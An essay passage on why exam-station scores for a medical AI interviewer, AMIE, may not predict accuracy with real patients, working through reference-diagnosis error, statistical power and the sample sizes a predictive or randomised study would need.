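At an examination station, the complaint posted on the door is the patient's reason for coming. But two patients in Boston had to leave the study during their conversations because the recorded reasons for their appointments didn't match what they wanted to discuss, which was related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. An interviewer that goes straight to questions about the recorded complaint could miss what the patient wants to discuss, and examination cases rarely test for this.

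A written case also contains all the information needed to mark it. AMIE had no access to the Boston patients' medical records, so it relied on what they could remember about their medicines and past illnesses. Older patients with long lists of medicines took much longer to interview. The clinician could look up a patient's medicines and past illnesses, or press on a sore spot to examine it.

Doctors don't have to reach a diagnosis by the end of a real consultation. They can ask a patient to come back in a week if a cough hasn't gone, and how the illness has changed by then can help them diagnose it. An examination station ends after 15 minutes, so examiners can give marks for sensible follow-up advice but can't see whether the patient followed it or what happened next.

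Without a certain final diagnosis, a system's score also depends on errors in the records. Suppose the recorded diagnosis is right in 85% of cases and the system is right in 80%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong diagnosis. The system would then match the records in only 68% of cases (0.80 × 0.85). If clinicians sometimes adopt the system's suggestions, the two will match more often even if neither becomes more accurate. A score of 75% in a clinic may therefore mean something quite different from 75% at an examination station.

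### What a predictive study would need

A study of whether examination scores predict results with patients needs many systems, because each system provides only one data point. If ten systems had a correlation of 0.59 between their examination scores and their accuracy with patients, the approximate 95% confidence interval would run from −0.06 to 0.89. With 30 systems and the same correlation, it would still run from 0.29 to 0.78.

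Each system would also need to interview many patients. Suppose true accuracy varies across systems with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each system interviews 98 people, as in Boston. Chance would add a standard error of about 5 points to each result, so half the observed variance would be noise. A true correlation of 0.60 would then appear as about 0.42 (0.60 × √0.5), even if the examination scores were perfectly reliable.

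Randomising patients between two versions of the same system would be more practical. The versions could differ mainly in how well they score on the examination, for instance because only one is instructed to ask discriminating questions. All patients would see a clinician afterwards, which would make it easier to justify using the weaker version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in top-3 accuracy from 65% to 75%, researchers would need about 330 patients per version. They would need far more to detect differences in patient outcomes. For a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, they would need roughly 10,800 per version, before allowing for patients who share a clinician. For deaths and hospital admissions, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting even a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

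Clinicians should record their own diagnosis before they see the system's list, so that the reference diagnosis is independent of it. Researchers should also follow up patients whose illness seemed trivial, since a missed emergency may be discovered only at another hospital. They should keep the system the same throughout the study. In Boston, the team switched AMIE to a smaller model after 50 conversations because responses were slow, so the results come from two different systems.

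The study should test several examination scores, because a plain checklist, schema coverage, a global rating and recall at *k* could each predict something different, as the communication and checklist scores did for Canadian doctors. It should also include a complaint-only list and a general test such as GSM8K, which measures arithmetic. If the arithmetic test predicts accuracy with patients as well as the interview score does, the interview score adds no predictive value.

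Models change faster than researchers can publish clinical studies of them. The model in the Boston study was at least 18 months old when *The Lancet* published the results. A score with a known relationship to patient outcomes would stay useful longer than a trial of one product, because researchers could apply it to the next model. They would have to keep checking that relationship, though, because a developer could raise a model's score by training it on the marking criteria without improving patient outcomes.
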